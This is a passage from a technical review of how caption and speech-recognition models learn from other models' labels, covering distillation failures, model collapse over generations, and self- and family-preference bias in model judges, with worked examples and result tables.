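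Yang and colleagues also had the teacher take over the student's solutions after 256 tokens. Given 512 more tokens, the teacher finished 16% of the solutions that the student had failed to finish, compared with about 80% of those that the student had finished. Throughout the unfinished solutions, the teacher's probability of stopping was below 0.1%, so its feedback trained the student to continue. The finished and unfinished solutions were for different problems, though, so difficulty may again explain part of the difference.

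Without a filter, copying can pass on the same habit of leaving solutions unfinished. A student that copied 300 unfiltered solutions finished 62% of its own, the same share as with on-policy distillation. With 900 problems, the student reached 47.3% accuracy when the filter kept every finished solution, right or wrong, and 48.1% when it kept only correct ones. Most of the filter's benefit therefore seems to come from removing unfinished solutions.

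Nothing comparable worked for on-policy distillation. The team tried using only the student's finished attempts, reversing the direction of the divergence, giving long and short attempts equal weight, and sampling the attempts at a lower temperature. The student still finished only 60% to 64% of its solutions. Telling the teacher to finish also did not clearly help it complete the student's failed solutions.

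A stronger test would repeat the experiment with a teacher trained to finish from the points where the student gets stuck, because Geometry3K differs from ChartQA in much more than how often the teacher finishes. The study also covers only one family of models. Until someone runs that test, a developer can at least check how the teacher continues the student's attempts before using its feedback, since the teacher's results on its own solutions don't show this.

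### When the teacher goes along with a misreading

Feedback can also fail because the teacher continues from the student's text. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPD-Aha*, studied a teacher that was given a sharper view of the relevant part of the picture than the student. When the student had misread the picture, the teacher favoured the correct answer early in the response. Around the midpoint, after more of the mistaken explanation, it began to favour the student's wrong answer. The two models then agreed, so the feedback no longer corrected the mistake. The student made this error first and did not inherit it, but a low training loss would make it look as if the student had learned the right answer.

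Qiu and colleagues found that the picture still influenced the teacher's predictions at this point. To bring out that influence, they ran the teacher twice on the same text, once with the picture and once with a blank image, and trained the student towards

q(v) ∝ T(v | picture, text)^(1+β) / T(v | blank, text)^β

The larger β is, the more the target favours words that the picture makes more likely. The audio study by Li, Han and colleagues applies the same formula to the teacher's probabilities with and without the recording. Suppose a student has written "the dog is", and the teacher gives "barking" 60% and "whining" 40% with the recording, but 90% and 10% without it. With β = 1, the target becomes 20% for "barking" and 80% for "whining", because the recording made only "whining" more likely.

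Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised average accuracy on six image tests by 4.0 points for a 4B student and 3.2 for a 9B one. The gains on the three audio tests were 1.1 and 1.5 points. The formula should help most with mistakes that come from guessing from the text. If the teacher misperceives the input, as when a pacemaker on an X-ray leads it to report an enlarged heart, the picture makes the wrong word more likely, and the formula would strengthen the error. Neither study tested this.

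### Does the student need accurate feedback?

In text-only work on mathematics, students improved even when much of the feedback was wrong. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked whether teachers raised the probability of correct final answers and lowered that of wrong ones. A 4B teacher's feedback was misleading for 31% of answers, and a 235B teacher's for 51%. The larger teacher lowered the probability of nearly every answer, right or wrong. Students trained only on attempts with misleading feedback improved about as much as students trained without misleading feedback.

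Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and made the student's least likely tokens even less likely. This worked about as well as feedback from the 4B teacher. They suggest that on-policy distillation may mainly discourage a student from choosing unlikely tokens and pass on little of the teacher's knowledge.

If that were true of perception models, they might inherit few factual errors through feedback. But the student in these experiments could already solve some of the problems, and suppressing unlikely words cannot teach a model to recognise an instrument it doesn't already know. The failure to finish on Geometry3K also suggests that a teacher's behaviour can affect the student even if the teacher's knowledge doesn't.

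The theory is more favourable to feedback, at least for random errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a teacher that makes a mistake with probability η at each of H steps. The chance that all H steps are correct is (1 − η)^H, so if η is 1%, only about 5% of 300-step answers have no mistakes. The number of answers that a student needs to learn by copying grows exponentially with their length. With feedback on the student's own attempts, the number grows at most with the square of the length.

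This analysis assumes that the student's training method can account for known error patterns. When the patterns are unknown, the guarantee for feedback requires

1 − η > ηρ

where ρ is the largest share of the mistakes that goes to any one wrong choice. As with wrong labels, the right choice must be more common than any single wrong one. Feedback therefore doesn't remove the problem of systematic errors. If a teacher makes the same mistake on most pictures of buses, the guarantee does not apply there.

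### Using the labels as rewards

A recogniser can also learn from another model's transcripts without copying their words. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* tests this on about 54 hours of telephone calls to a bank. The student generates four transcripts of each recording, and each transcript gets a reward of 1 minus its word error rate against Whisper's transcript. Training then makes transcripts with above-average rewards more likely, as Omni-R1 does with answers to multiple-choice questions.

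Suppose Whisper writes "morgan" where the caller says "mortgage". If all four of the student's transcripts contain "mortgage", they all lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the average reward cancels the loss. Training reinforces "morgan" only if the student has written it in at least one of the transcripts.

The table gives word error rates on new calls. The student's rate before this training was 66.4%.

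| Labels | Copying | Labels as rewards | Copying, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 32.1% | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 17.2% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Human | 10.3% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

The study also found that the copying student reproduced nearly all of Whisper's wrong words. The student trained with rewards reproduced 68% of them in recordings where Whisper had made one mistake, and 27% in recordings with 11 or more. Some of the copying student's repetition may come from memorising its training transcripts, so the error rates on new calls are better evidence of harm.

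Copying first removes most of the advantage. Whisper's wrong words appeared in 10% to 30% of the student's attempts before any copying and in more than 95% afterwards. Distil-Whisper, which began with parts of its labeller, might benefit less for the same reason. The method also needs a student that can already write roughly correct transcripts. The English-trained student could not write Hindi or Hebrew script, so it had to copy first for those languages.

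### Model collapse

When a student labels the data for its successor, small losses can add up. Model collapse is the progressive decline of models trained on the output of earlier generations. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe each generation's training data as a mixture:

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ Pₜ

D₀ is the human data, Pₜ is the output of the current model, and λₜ is the share of model-written data. If λₜ is 1, each model learns only from the one before it.

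Rare things tend to disappear first. If a captioner mentions an accordion in one caption out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a set of 1,000 captions will contain no mention of one. The next model, trained only on those captions, may then stop mentioning accordions, and its successors can't learn the word from captions that don't contain it. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this early loss of rare cases from late collapse, in which the output as a whole loses the variety or structure of the original data.

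Repeated self-training can also correct some errors, since each generation may average away random mistakes in the labels. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a trade-off between removing noise and forgetting the signal. Training for too long in each round makes harm more likely. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a model repeatedly labelled which words speakers emphasise. With 50 passes through the data per round, its F1 score fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one setting, whereas 10 passes per round gave the most consistent accuracy.

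A fault in the software can look like rapid collapse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained text models on their own output using vLLM, a popular program for running language models. If a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same sequence of random numbers for every text in it. Reusing the seed in the next generation makes the same phrases more likely again. For one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. It was still 95% when they changed the seed each generation.

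With a separate seed for every text, five of eight models declined only slowly. The other three became incoherent, even though their share of unique sequences stayed high. The experiments covered only text models, but captioning software that reuses seeds in the same way could produce the same false alarm.

### BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion over ten generations

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) repeatedly trained a captioner, BLIP-2, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, each on its own output. They started with 1,000 captioned COCO pictures. In each generation, BLIP-2 generated new captions for the pictures and then trained on those captions. In a separate experiment, Stable Diffusion generated new pictures from the original captions and then trained on those pictures.

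Stable Diffusion's pictures became less varied, as earlier work on collapse would predict, but BLIP-2's captions became more varied. By the tenth generation, BLIP-2 used about 200 more distinct tokens on the test pictures than a version trained on human captions. Xie and Hu list generic phrasing as a sign of collapse in captioners, but these captions instead developed broken grammar and became less like human captions.

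Hu and colleagues then used the two models together. In one arrangement, a frozen copy of one model relabelled the other's output. For example, BLIP-2 wrote a new caption for each picture Stable Diffusion generated. In the other, both models also trained on the results. The table shows quality after ten generations. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, so lower is better. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, so higher is better.

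| Arrangement | Pictures: FID | Captions: BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| With a frozen model relabelling | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models training together | 312.5 | 0.009 |

Relabelling may help because it makes captions and pictures match again. If BLIP-2 adds a handbag that isn't in the picture to a caption, a frozen Stable Diffusion can generate a new picture that contains one, which makes the caption true of the new picture. When both models train on each other's output, neither keeps a stable link between words and pictures.

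The benefit is clearer for pictures than for captions, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. BLEU-4 was 0.039 when the original BLIP-2 wrote the captions once and every generation reused them. Keeping the first labels may therefore work at least as well as having the student write new ones. All the caption scores are very low, partly because BLIP-2's captions were much longer than COCO's from the start. Some of the decline comes from overfitting, since there were only 1,000 pictures, and the models trained on human data overfit too.

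### Why a rising alignment score can hide damage

In the same experiment, BLIP-2's CLIPScore, the measure of alignment, rose until the third generation and then fell. Its CIDEr score, which compares captions with human ones and gives more weight to informative words, peaked in the fifth. Stable Diffusion's CLIPScore rose throughout the ten generations.

CLIPScore responds strongly to objects and their properties but only weakly to grammar. A caption such as "dog ball grass red collar running" could score well because it names everything in the picture. BLIP-2's larger vocabulary probably raised its score this way while its sentences got worse.

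For generated pictures, the score can rise because detail disappears. Suppose the caption is "a cat on a car". A picture of a cat on a car in a busy street contains people, signs and shops that the caption doesn't mention. If the generator stops drawing the street, the picture matches the caption more closely but loses most of its content. Hu and colleagues saw background details disappear in this way.

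The score also treats each pair separately. If a generator drew almost the same cat for a hundred different captions about cats, every pair could match well, and the average would not reveal the lack of variety. A developer who trains over several generations therefore needs to measure variety too. Models can score well on variety while producing incoherent text, as Liu and Han's did, so the developer should also compare a sample with human references.

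### Does keeping human data prevent collapse?

Researchers broadly agree that replacing all human data in every generation is dangerous. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this replacement leads to collapse in a simple statistical model, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that keeping any fixed share of real data limits how far the models can drift. *Context Collapse*, however, cites a result that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

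These results are compatible because they use different standards. A model can stop getting worse and still be much worse than one trained on human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose each student reproduces the rate of false handbags in its training captions and adds 2 percentage points of its own. With a share h of correct human captions in every generation, the error rate eₜ follows

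eₜ₊₁ = (1 − h) eₜ + 2

Without human captions, the error rate rises by 2 points each generation. With 10% human captions it levels off at 20%, and with 50% it levels off at 4%. The 20% rate is still ten times that of a student trained only on human captions.

The latest theory suggests that a guarantee of good quality may need far more human data than earlier work implied. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe the change in a model's output over time as

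dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

θ lists the model's probabilities for n possible outputs, and θ₀ lists the human ones. τ is the effect of the sampling temperature, ε is the training error, and μ is the number of fresh human examples per model-written one. A larger μ pulls the model more strongly towards the human data.

Earlier work measured how far θ was from its stable value using Euclidean distance. Marchi and colleagues point out that this makes very different models look similar when there are many possible outputs. If one model spreads its output evenly over half of 10,000 possibilities and another over the other half, they never produce the same output, yet the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. With a measure designed for probabilities, the distance between them stays at its maximum however many outputs there are.

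With the new measure, the amount of human data that guarantees a small error grows much faster with the number of possible outputs, n. In one example, the guarantee requires μ, the number of human examples per model-written one, to grow slightly faster than n^2.5, whereas the old analysis suggested n. For 100 possible outputs, μ would be on the order of 100,000, which no developer could supply. However, the theorem shows only that this amount is sufficient, and a much smaller amount may work in practice.

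As rules of thumb, Xie and Hu suggest that model-written data can make up 60% to 90% of the total for creative work, but at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. Only 13% of Canary's labels are human, which puts it outside most of these limits, yet it is more accurate than Whisper. But Canary is only a few generations removed from human data, and its developers filtered the labels, so its success is weak evidence of how a model would perform after ten rounds without filtering.

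Hu and colleagues did not test a mixture with human captions, so it is unknown how much human data would have stabilised BLIP-2. In captioning and transcription, unlike in most of the theory, the pictures and recordings can stay real even when models write all the text, which should help. Which inputs have human labels probably matters as much as how many do. If the labeller invents handbags only in pictures of buses, human captions of kitchens and beaches will raise the human share without correcting the mistake.

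## Scoring the student with a judge from the same family

Many teams score a student's captions with another model, the judge, because human ratings are slow to collect. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the output deserves, and family preference is the same tendency with related models' output. If the judge also wrote the student's training captions, or is related to the model that did, the student may score well partly because its captions resemble the judge's own.

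### How a judge scores a caption

A judge scores a caption from the picture, the caption and a set of instructions. Koyama and colleagues took their instructions from G-VEval, an existing method for scoring captions. The judge has to identify the main points of the picture, assess how well the caption covers them, and deduct for repetition and excess detail. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a whole number from 0 to 100. In a second version of the prompt, the judge also receives reference captions written by people.

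Some methods also weight each possible score by the probability the judge gives it and add the results. If a judge gives 80 a probability of 60% and 90 a probability of 40%, the final score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84. Such methods tend to agree better with human ratings.

The instructions don't specify which points are the main ones or how much detail is too much, so a judge may give a higher score to a caption that mentions what its own caption would have mentioned. Self-preference may also arise because a captioner writes words to which it assigns a high probability, and the same model does so again when it judges them. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier findings that text-only judges overrate text to which they assign a high probability.

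### Separating bias from quality

If a judge gives its own captions an average of 80 and another model's captions 70, the judge may be biased, or its captions may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how misleading this comparison can be. Their judges chose between answers to text prompts and came from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No model judged its own answers, so the study measures only family preference. The table gives win rates for two of the families, counting a split verdict as half a win.

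| Judge | Its own family's answers | Other families' answers, same judge | Its own family's answers, other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges both favour their own family by 7.6 points when the first column is compared with the last, which keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. The Qwen judge chose its own family's answers 16 points more often than the others, while the Yi judge chose its own slightly less often, but these gaps also depend on the quality of the answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and Yi's were the weakest, which the other judges' choices also reflect.

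Across the four families, the misleading comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers, so it measured quality almost exclusively.

### Twelve models that score each other

Koyama and colleagues apply the same idea to pictures in a method called Philautia-Eval:

1. **Caption.** Each of 12 models writes one sentence about each of 4,500 pictures, which gives 54,000 captions.
2. **Score.** Each model scores all 54,000 captions, once with human references and once without. This produces 1,296,000 scores. Averaging over the pictures gives a table of 12 captioners by 12 judges for each version.
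3. **Standardise by judge.** Some judges are more generous than others. With references, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Molmo gave 0.490. The researchers subtract each judge's average from its scores and divide by their standard deviation.
4. **Standardise by captioner.** Some models write better captions, which raises their scores from every judge. The researchers repeat the calculation for each captioner, using the 12 judges' scores for its captions.

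Suppose after step 3, the 12 scores for one model's captions average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model's score for its own captions is 0.9. Its final self-preference score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2. A score of zero would mean the model treats its own captions as the average judge does.

All 12 models had a positive score, with and without references. The table shows seven of them.

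| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

Human references lowered self-preference for some models and raised it for others, so adding them is not a dependable remedy.

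In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it the full score of 1, above the 0.761 it gave its own captions on average. Familiar wording could explain the high score, but Gemini may also have misread the picture in the same way when writing the caption and when judging it.

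### What the self-preference score leaves out

The score measures how far a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is √11, or about 3.32. InternVL comes close to this because the other judges' ratings of its captions were much closer to each other than to InternVL's own. If the others had agreed almost perfectly, a gap of one point out of 100 could have produced the same score. So a developer can't use these scores to work out how many places a model would gain in a ranking.

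One extreme judge can also distort the score. With references, LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions a standardised value of −3.25, the lowest in the table. This increased the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-VL and made its self-preference look small. Leaving LLaVA-1.5 out raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.93.

A model's self-preference may also be underestimated because several of the 12 models are related. If a model's relatives also favour its captions, they raise the average that its own score is compared with.

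The method also doesn't use human ratings of the 54,000 captions. It removes differences in quality that all the judges recognise, but a judge can differ from the rest because it is right. If one model reads small print better than the others, it may correctly credit its own captions for details that the other judges miss. This could explain some of the scores but is unlikely to explain all 12, since weaker models such as LLaVA-1.5 also favoured themselves.

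### Qwen-based models and the LLaVA family

Four of the 12 models contain a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Each of them scored the other three, and in nine of these 12 pairings the judge rated the other model's captions higher than the average judge did. This was the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. The four models come from different developers and have different image encoders, so the shared language model is a plausible cause.

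The count may be unreliable because each captioner's 12 values must add up to zero. LLaVA-1.5's very low score for Qwen2.5-VL therefore raises the other judges' scores for it, which could have turned some of the Qwen pairings positive in the table with references. Koyama and colleagues recalculated Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference without LLaVA-1.5, but they don't report a new count for the Qwen group.

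LLaVA-1.5 strongly favored its successors. Without references, its scores were 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision, about as high as many models' scores for themselves.

For LLaVA-NeXT, a shared language model is a possible alternative to the causes that Koyama and colleagues suggest, which are a reused connector and overlapping training data. The tested version of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-1.5 both use Vicuna and the CLIP image encoder. A reused connector is less likely than it seems, because the judge was the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 and the captioner was a 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT. Connectors for these two sizes have different numbers of parameters, so the two models can't contain the same one.

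Neither explanation fits LLaVA-OneVision, which has a Qwen2 language model and a SigLIP encoder. The most likely link is therefore training data, or a shared caption style that comes from it. To separate the causes, researchers could train several captioners with different language models on the same data, then train several with the same language model on different data.

### A panel of judges

Averaging several judges should dilute the preferences of any one of them. Koyama and colleagues built such a panel, Pomms. They fitted the weight of each judge on about 26,000 human ratings from Nebula, a dataset for testing caption scores, and added judges one at a time. The table shows how well each panel's ranking agreed with people's on two datasets, measured in Kendall's τ, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

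| Judge or panel | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| With Eagle2 added | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| With LLaVA-OneVision added | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| With DeepSeek-VL2 added | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL added | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |

Koyama and colleagues prefer the panel of five because its self-preference is closest to zero. Its agreement with people is slightly higher than GPT-4o's on Nebula but 2.5 points lower on Flickr8k-Expert. The panel of three does better than GPT-4o on both datasets and removes more than half of the self-preference, so it may be the better choice for a team that can't run five judges.

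A figure close to zero can result from preferences that cancel out. The panel of five scored DeepSeek-VL2's captions at 0.67 and LLaVA-OneVision's at −0.90, although both models were members. It also scored the captions of Qwen2.5-VL, which was not a member, at 0.67. However, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision both contain Qwen language models, and averaging would not remove a preference that they share.

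### Students trained on the judge's output

A judge can also favour a student that learned from its output. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. In their text-only experiments, described earlier, two models each labelled data for one student and then judged both. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i) be that student's average win rate under the two judges. The preference leakage score is

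½ × [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

In the earlier comparison, this score fell as the labeller and judge became less closely related, from 23.6% when they were the same model to 19.3% when the labeller was trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts, 8.9% when they were different models in the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series.

The score is an average over two judges, so it doesn't show that both are biased. If one judge gave each student 50% and the other gave its own student 60%, the score would still be 10%. The score also depends on which models a team compares. With Qwen students instead of Mistral ones, it was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini but only 1.7% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The second figure may be low because GPT-4o and LLaMA prefer similar answers, in which case both could be biased in the same direction without affecting the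 score.

Several conditions changed the size of the effect:

- **Training method.** The score was 23.6% for students that copied the labeller's answers and 5.2% for students that learned from its choices between pairs of answers. It was −2.7% when the students only received a few of the labeller's answers as examples in the prompt.
- **Share of model-written data.** The score rose with the share of training data from the related labeller, and there was no safe minimum below which it disappeared.
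- **Size of the student.** The smallest students had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as formatting.
- **Type of question.** Mathematics questions, which have a definite answer, showed the least bias. Writing and programming showed more.

The effect is untested in captioning, but the first, third and fourth of these are reasons to expect it there. Small students often copy a large labeller's text, and many different captions can be right.

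### Style as the carrier

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing, so their preference doesn't seem to depend on identifying the student. It depends at least partly on style. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

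Captions also have recognisable styles, which a student trained on them could learn. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) trained a text classifier on 30,000 captions from each of several models, and the classifier identified the right captioner 99.70% of the time.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and compared its verdicts with human choices. They measured bias as the share of the student's losses that GPT-4 wrongly counted as wins, minus the share of the student's wins that it wrongly counted as losses. An impartial judge would score about zero, but GPT-4 scored 17.8 points. Neither instructing GPT-4 to avoid the bias (18.3) nor paraphrasing the answers (18.7) reduced the score. The most effective remedy was to measure the bias and correct GPT-4's scores for it with the help of a separate set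 of examples, which lowered it to 7.3.

The effect on an actual ranking was small, though it was measured on only three models. The Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote.

### Why studies of text judges disagree

Researchers who study text-only judges disagree about how common self-preference and family preference are. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four families they tested favoured their own family, by 3.4 points (Llama) to 8.4 points (Gemma). The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a recent AlpacaEval top ten.

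The preference remained after the researchers controlled for the length, style and estimated quality of the answers. Two people also compared a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and adding their choices to the statistical model did not reduce the preference. But the two agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed some differences in quality.

Judges seem to prefer their own family's answers partly because those answers are familiar. On average, they gave about twice as much probability to each word fragment in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since a good answer may also be easier to predict.

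Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found a preference in only some families. They had people and nine models score 5,364 answers and fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f + error

Here a is how generously the judge scores answers in general, and b is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The term s applies only to the judge's own answers, and f only to answers from other models in its family. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, and people give 0.5 to both an answer by the judge and one by an unrelated model. The judge then gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

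GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were often small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 0.02 apart, which is roughly the size of the bias.

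Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no detectable preference among model judges for their own text. He reanalysed an earlier experiment in which five models chose between a person's description and a model's description of a product, research paper or film. The models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the quality of the text and the judge's general preference for model-written text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true difference could be zero.

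The experiment was large enough to detect a preference of five points 97% of the time, so a lack of data doesn't explain why Żatuchin found less than Awuni and colleagues did. But the tasks were different. In the earlier experiment, the alternative was always a human text, and all the models strongly preferred text by any model. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The study also tested models from 2024 and earlier, and only one pair came from the same company. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says readers should take this into account.

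If judges share a bias toward model-written text, it can also affect caption scores. A student trained on model-written captions might outscore one trained on human captions under every available judge, related or not. Changing the judge would not reveal this bias, but human ratings could.

Results from newer benchmarks are also mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures how much more each judge favors a related model than humans do, and compares that excess with the excess among six control judges. For most pairs of judge and related model, the excess was larger than among the controls. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of family preference except when the only judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the judge that agreed least with people.

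The task may explain some of the disagreement. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used judges from three companies to score translations from English into another language and back. The judges only had to decide whether the meaning had survived, and for most sentences the prompt stated that meaning. The judges scored models from their own company just 0.025 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, mostly because of the Google judge. A captioning team could similarly narrow the task by asking whether a picture shows three limousines instead of how good a caption is.

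### The order of the answers

A judge that chooses between two captions may also favour whichever comes first. Awuni and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. If a judge had a steady preference but made random slips, picking the better answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's verdicts differed in 78.8% of cases, so random slips alone can't explain the reversals.

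Presenting both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie removes this advantage, but it can also hide family preference. When the researchers counted only pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. The higher figure comes from a selected set of pairs, so it is not a better estimate.

### Judges that read about a recording

Many models that judge audio captions never receive the recording. For *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models from OpenAI and Google described 1,000 recordings of sounds, music and speech. GPT-4.1 then compared each description with reference captions and scored it out of 10 for accuracy, for completeness and for absence of hallucination. The overall score is the average of the three.

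GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, and so are seven of the 13 models it scored. Google's models still took the first three places. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.00, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-4o Audio, scored 5.65. If GPT-4.1 scores OpenAI models too generously, the effect was too small to put one of them first. This bias could still have narrowed the gap, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge may introduce bias. A simple check would be to score the same descriptions with a Google model.

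The way the benchmark defines hallucination may have a larger effect. A judge without the recording can only check whether the references support a detail. If birds are singing in the background and the references don't mention them, a model that reports the birds loses points. A model that says very little is less likely to lose points this way. GPT-4o Mini Audio had the best hallucination score, 7.90, but an accuracy of only 1.63. Without the hallucination score, GPT-4o Audio would drop from fourth place to fifth, behind Gemini 3 Flash.

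A judge that doesn't receive the recording can't mishear it, but it depends entirely on the accuracy of the text it reads. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of three judges from different developers, each of which compares captions with a written description of how a person speaks. It also describes a test of the panel in which people listen to the recording and choose the better of two captions without reading the description. This test can show whether the judges reward fluent details that nobody can hear.

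### Judges that receive the recording

A judge with access to the audio can still base its score on the wrong features. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) points out that developers often assume a judge with access to the audio reliably uses tone and delivery. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that rate speech quality. They changed one property of a clip at a time and compared the results with the choices of 15 listeners. The table gives the average for the five models that can compare two clips, with ties counted as half.

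| Changed clip | Judges preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Fuller wording with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

People also preferred louder clips, but turning up the volume doesn't make a speech synthesiser better, so the researchers count this preference as an error. The judges differed most clearly from people in how they responded to fuller wording. Length was not the reason, because the judges chose a short sentence only 41% of the time when it was padded with silence and 46% of the time when it was spoken twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose fuller wording 70.1% of the time, and still did so 69.5% of the time when told to ignore length.

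The judges' explanations rarely revealed these influences. When one judge, UniSRM, compared clips at different volumes, it never used words such as "loud" or "volume" and wrote instead about naturalness and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). A developer who reads the explanations to check for bias would probably miss the effect of volume.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether judges favour speech from their own model family. Four of the six judges were built on Qwen2.5-Omni, and they did not favour speech from the synthesiser Qwen3-TTS over speech from three others. This is weak evidence about captions, where the model under test chooses the words. The researchers took the spoken sentences from existing datasets, so the clips contained no wording by a Qwen model that the judges could have favoured.

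## When labeller, student and judge make the same mistake

A judge can overrate a student without favouring it. Suppose a labeller mistakes a bus's wing mirror for a handbag, the student learns this mistake, and the judge makes it too. The judge would accept "handbag" from any model, but models related to the judge are likely to share its mistakes more often, so shared errors can raise their scores just as family preference does. Rewriting the captions in a neutral style, which reduced the bias of text judges, wouldn't help because the captions would still mention a handbag.

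### An impartial judge with the student's errors

In an invented example, a student answers yes-or-no questions about pictures and gets 70% of them right. The judge gets 80% of the same questions right, and it marks the student's answer correct whenever it matches its own. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Student's score |
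|---|---|---|---|
| None in common | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Independent | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| All the judge's errors are also the student's | 70% | 20% | 90% |

The student's true accuracy is 70% in every row. If b is the share of questions that the student and judge both get wrong, the score is 0.5 + 2b. The score equals the true accuracy only when b is 10%, and even then the judge accepts wrong answers to 10% of the questions and rejects right answers to another 10%.

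Shared errors can also make an improvement look like a decline. If the team in the last row corrects exactly the 20% of answers that both models got wrong, the student's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but its score from the judge falls from 90% to 70% because the judge rejects every corrected answer.

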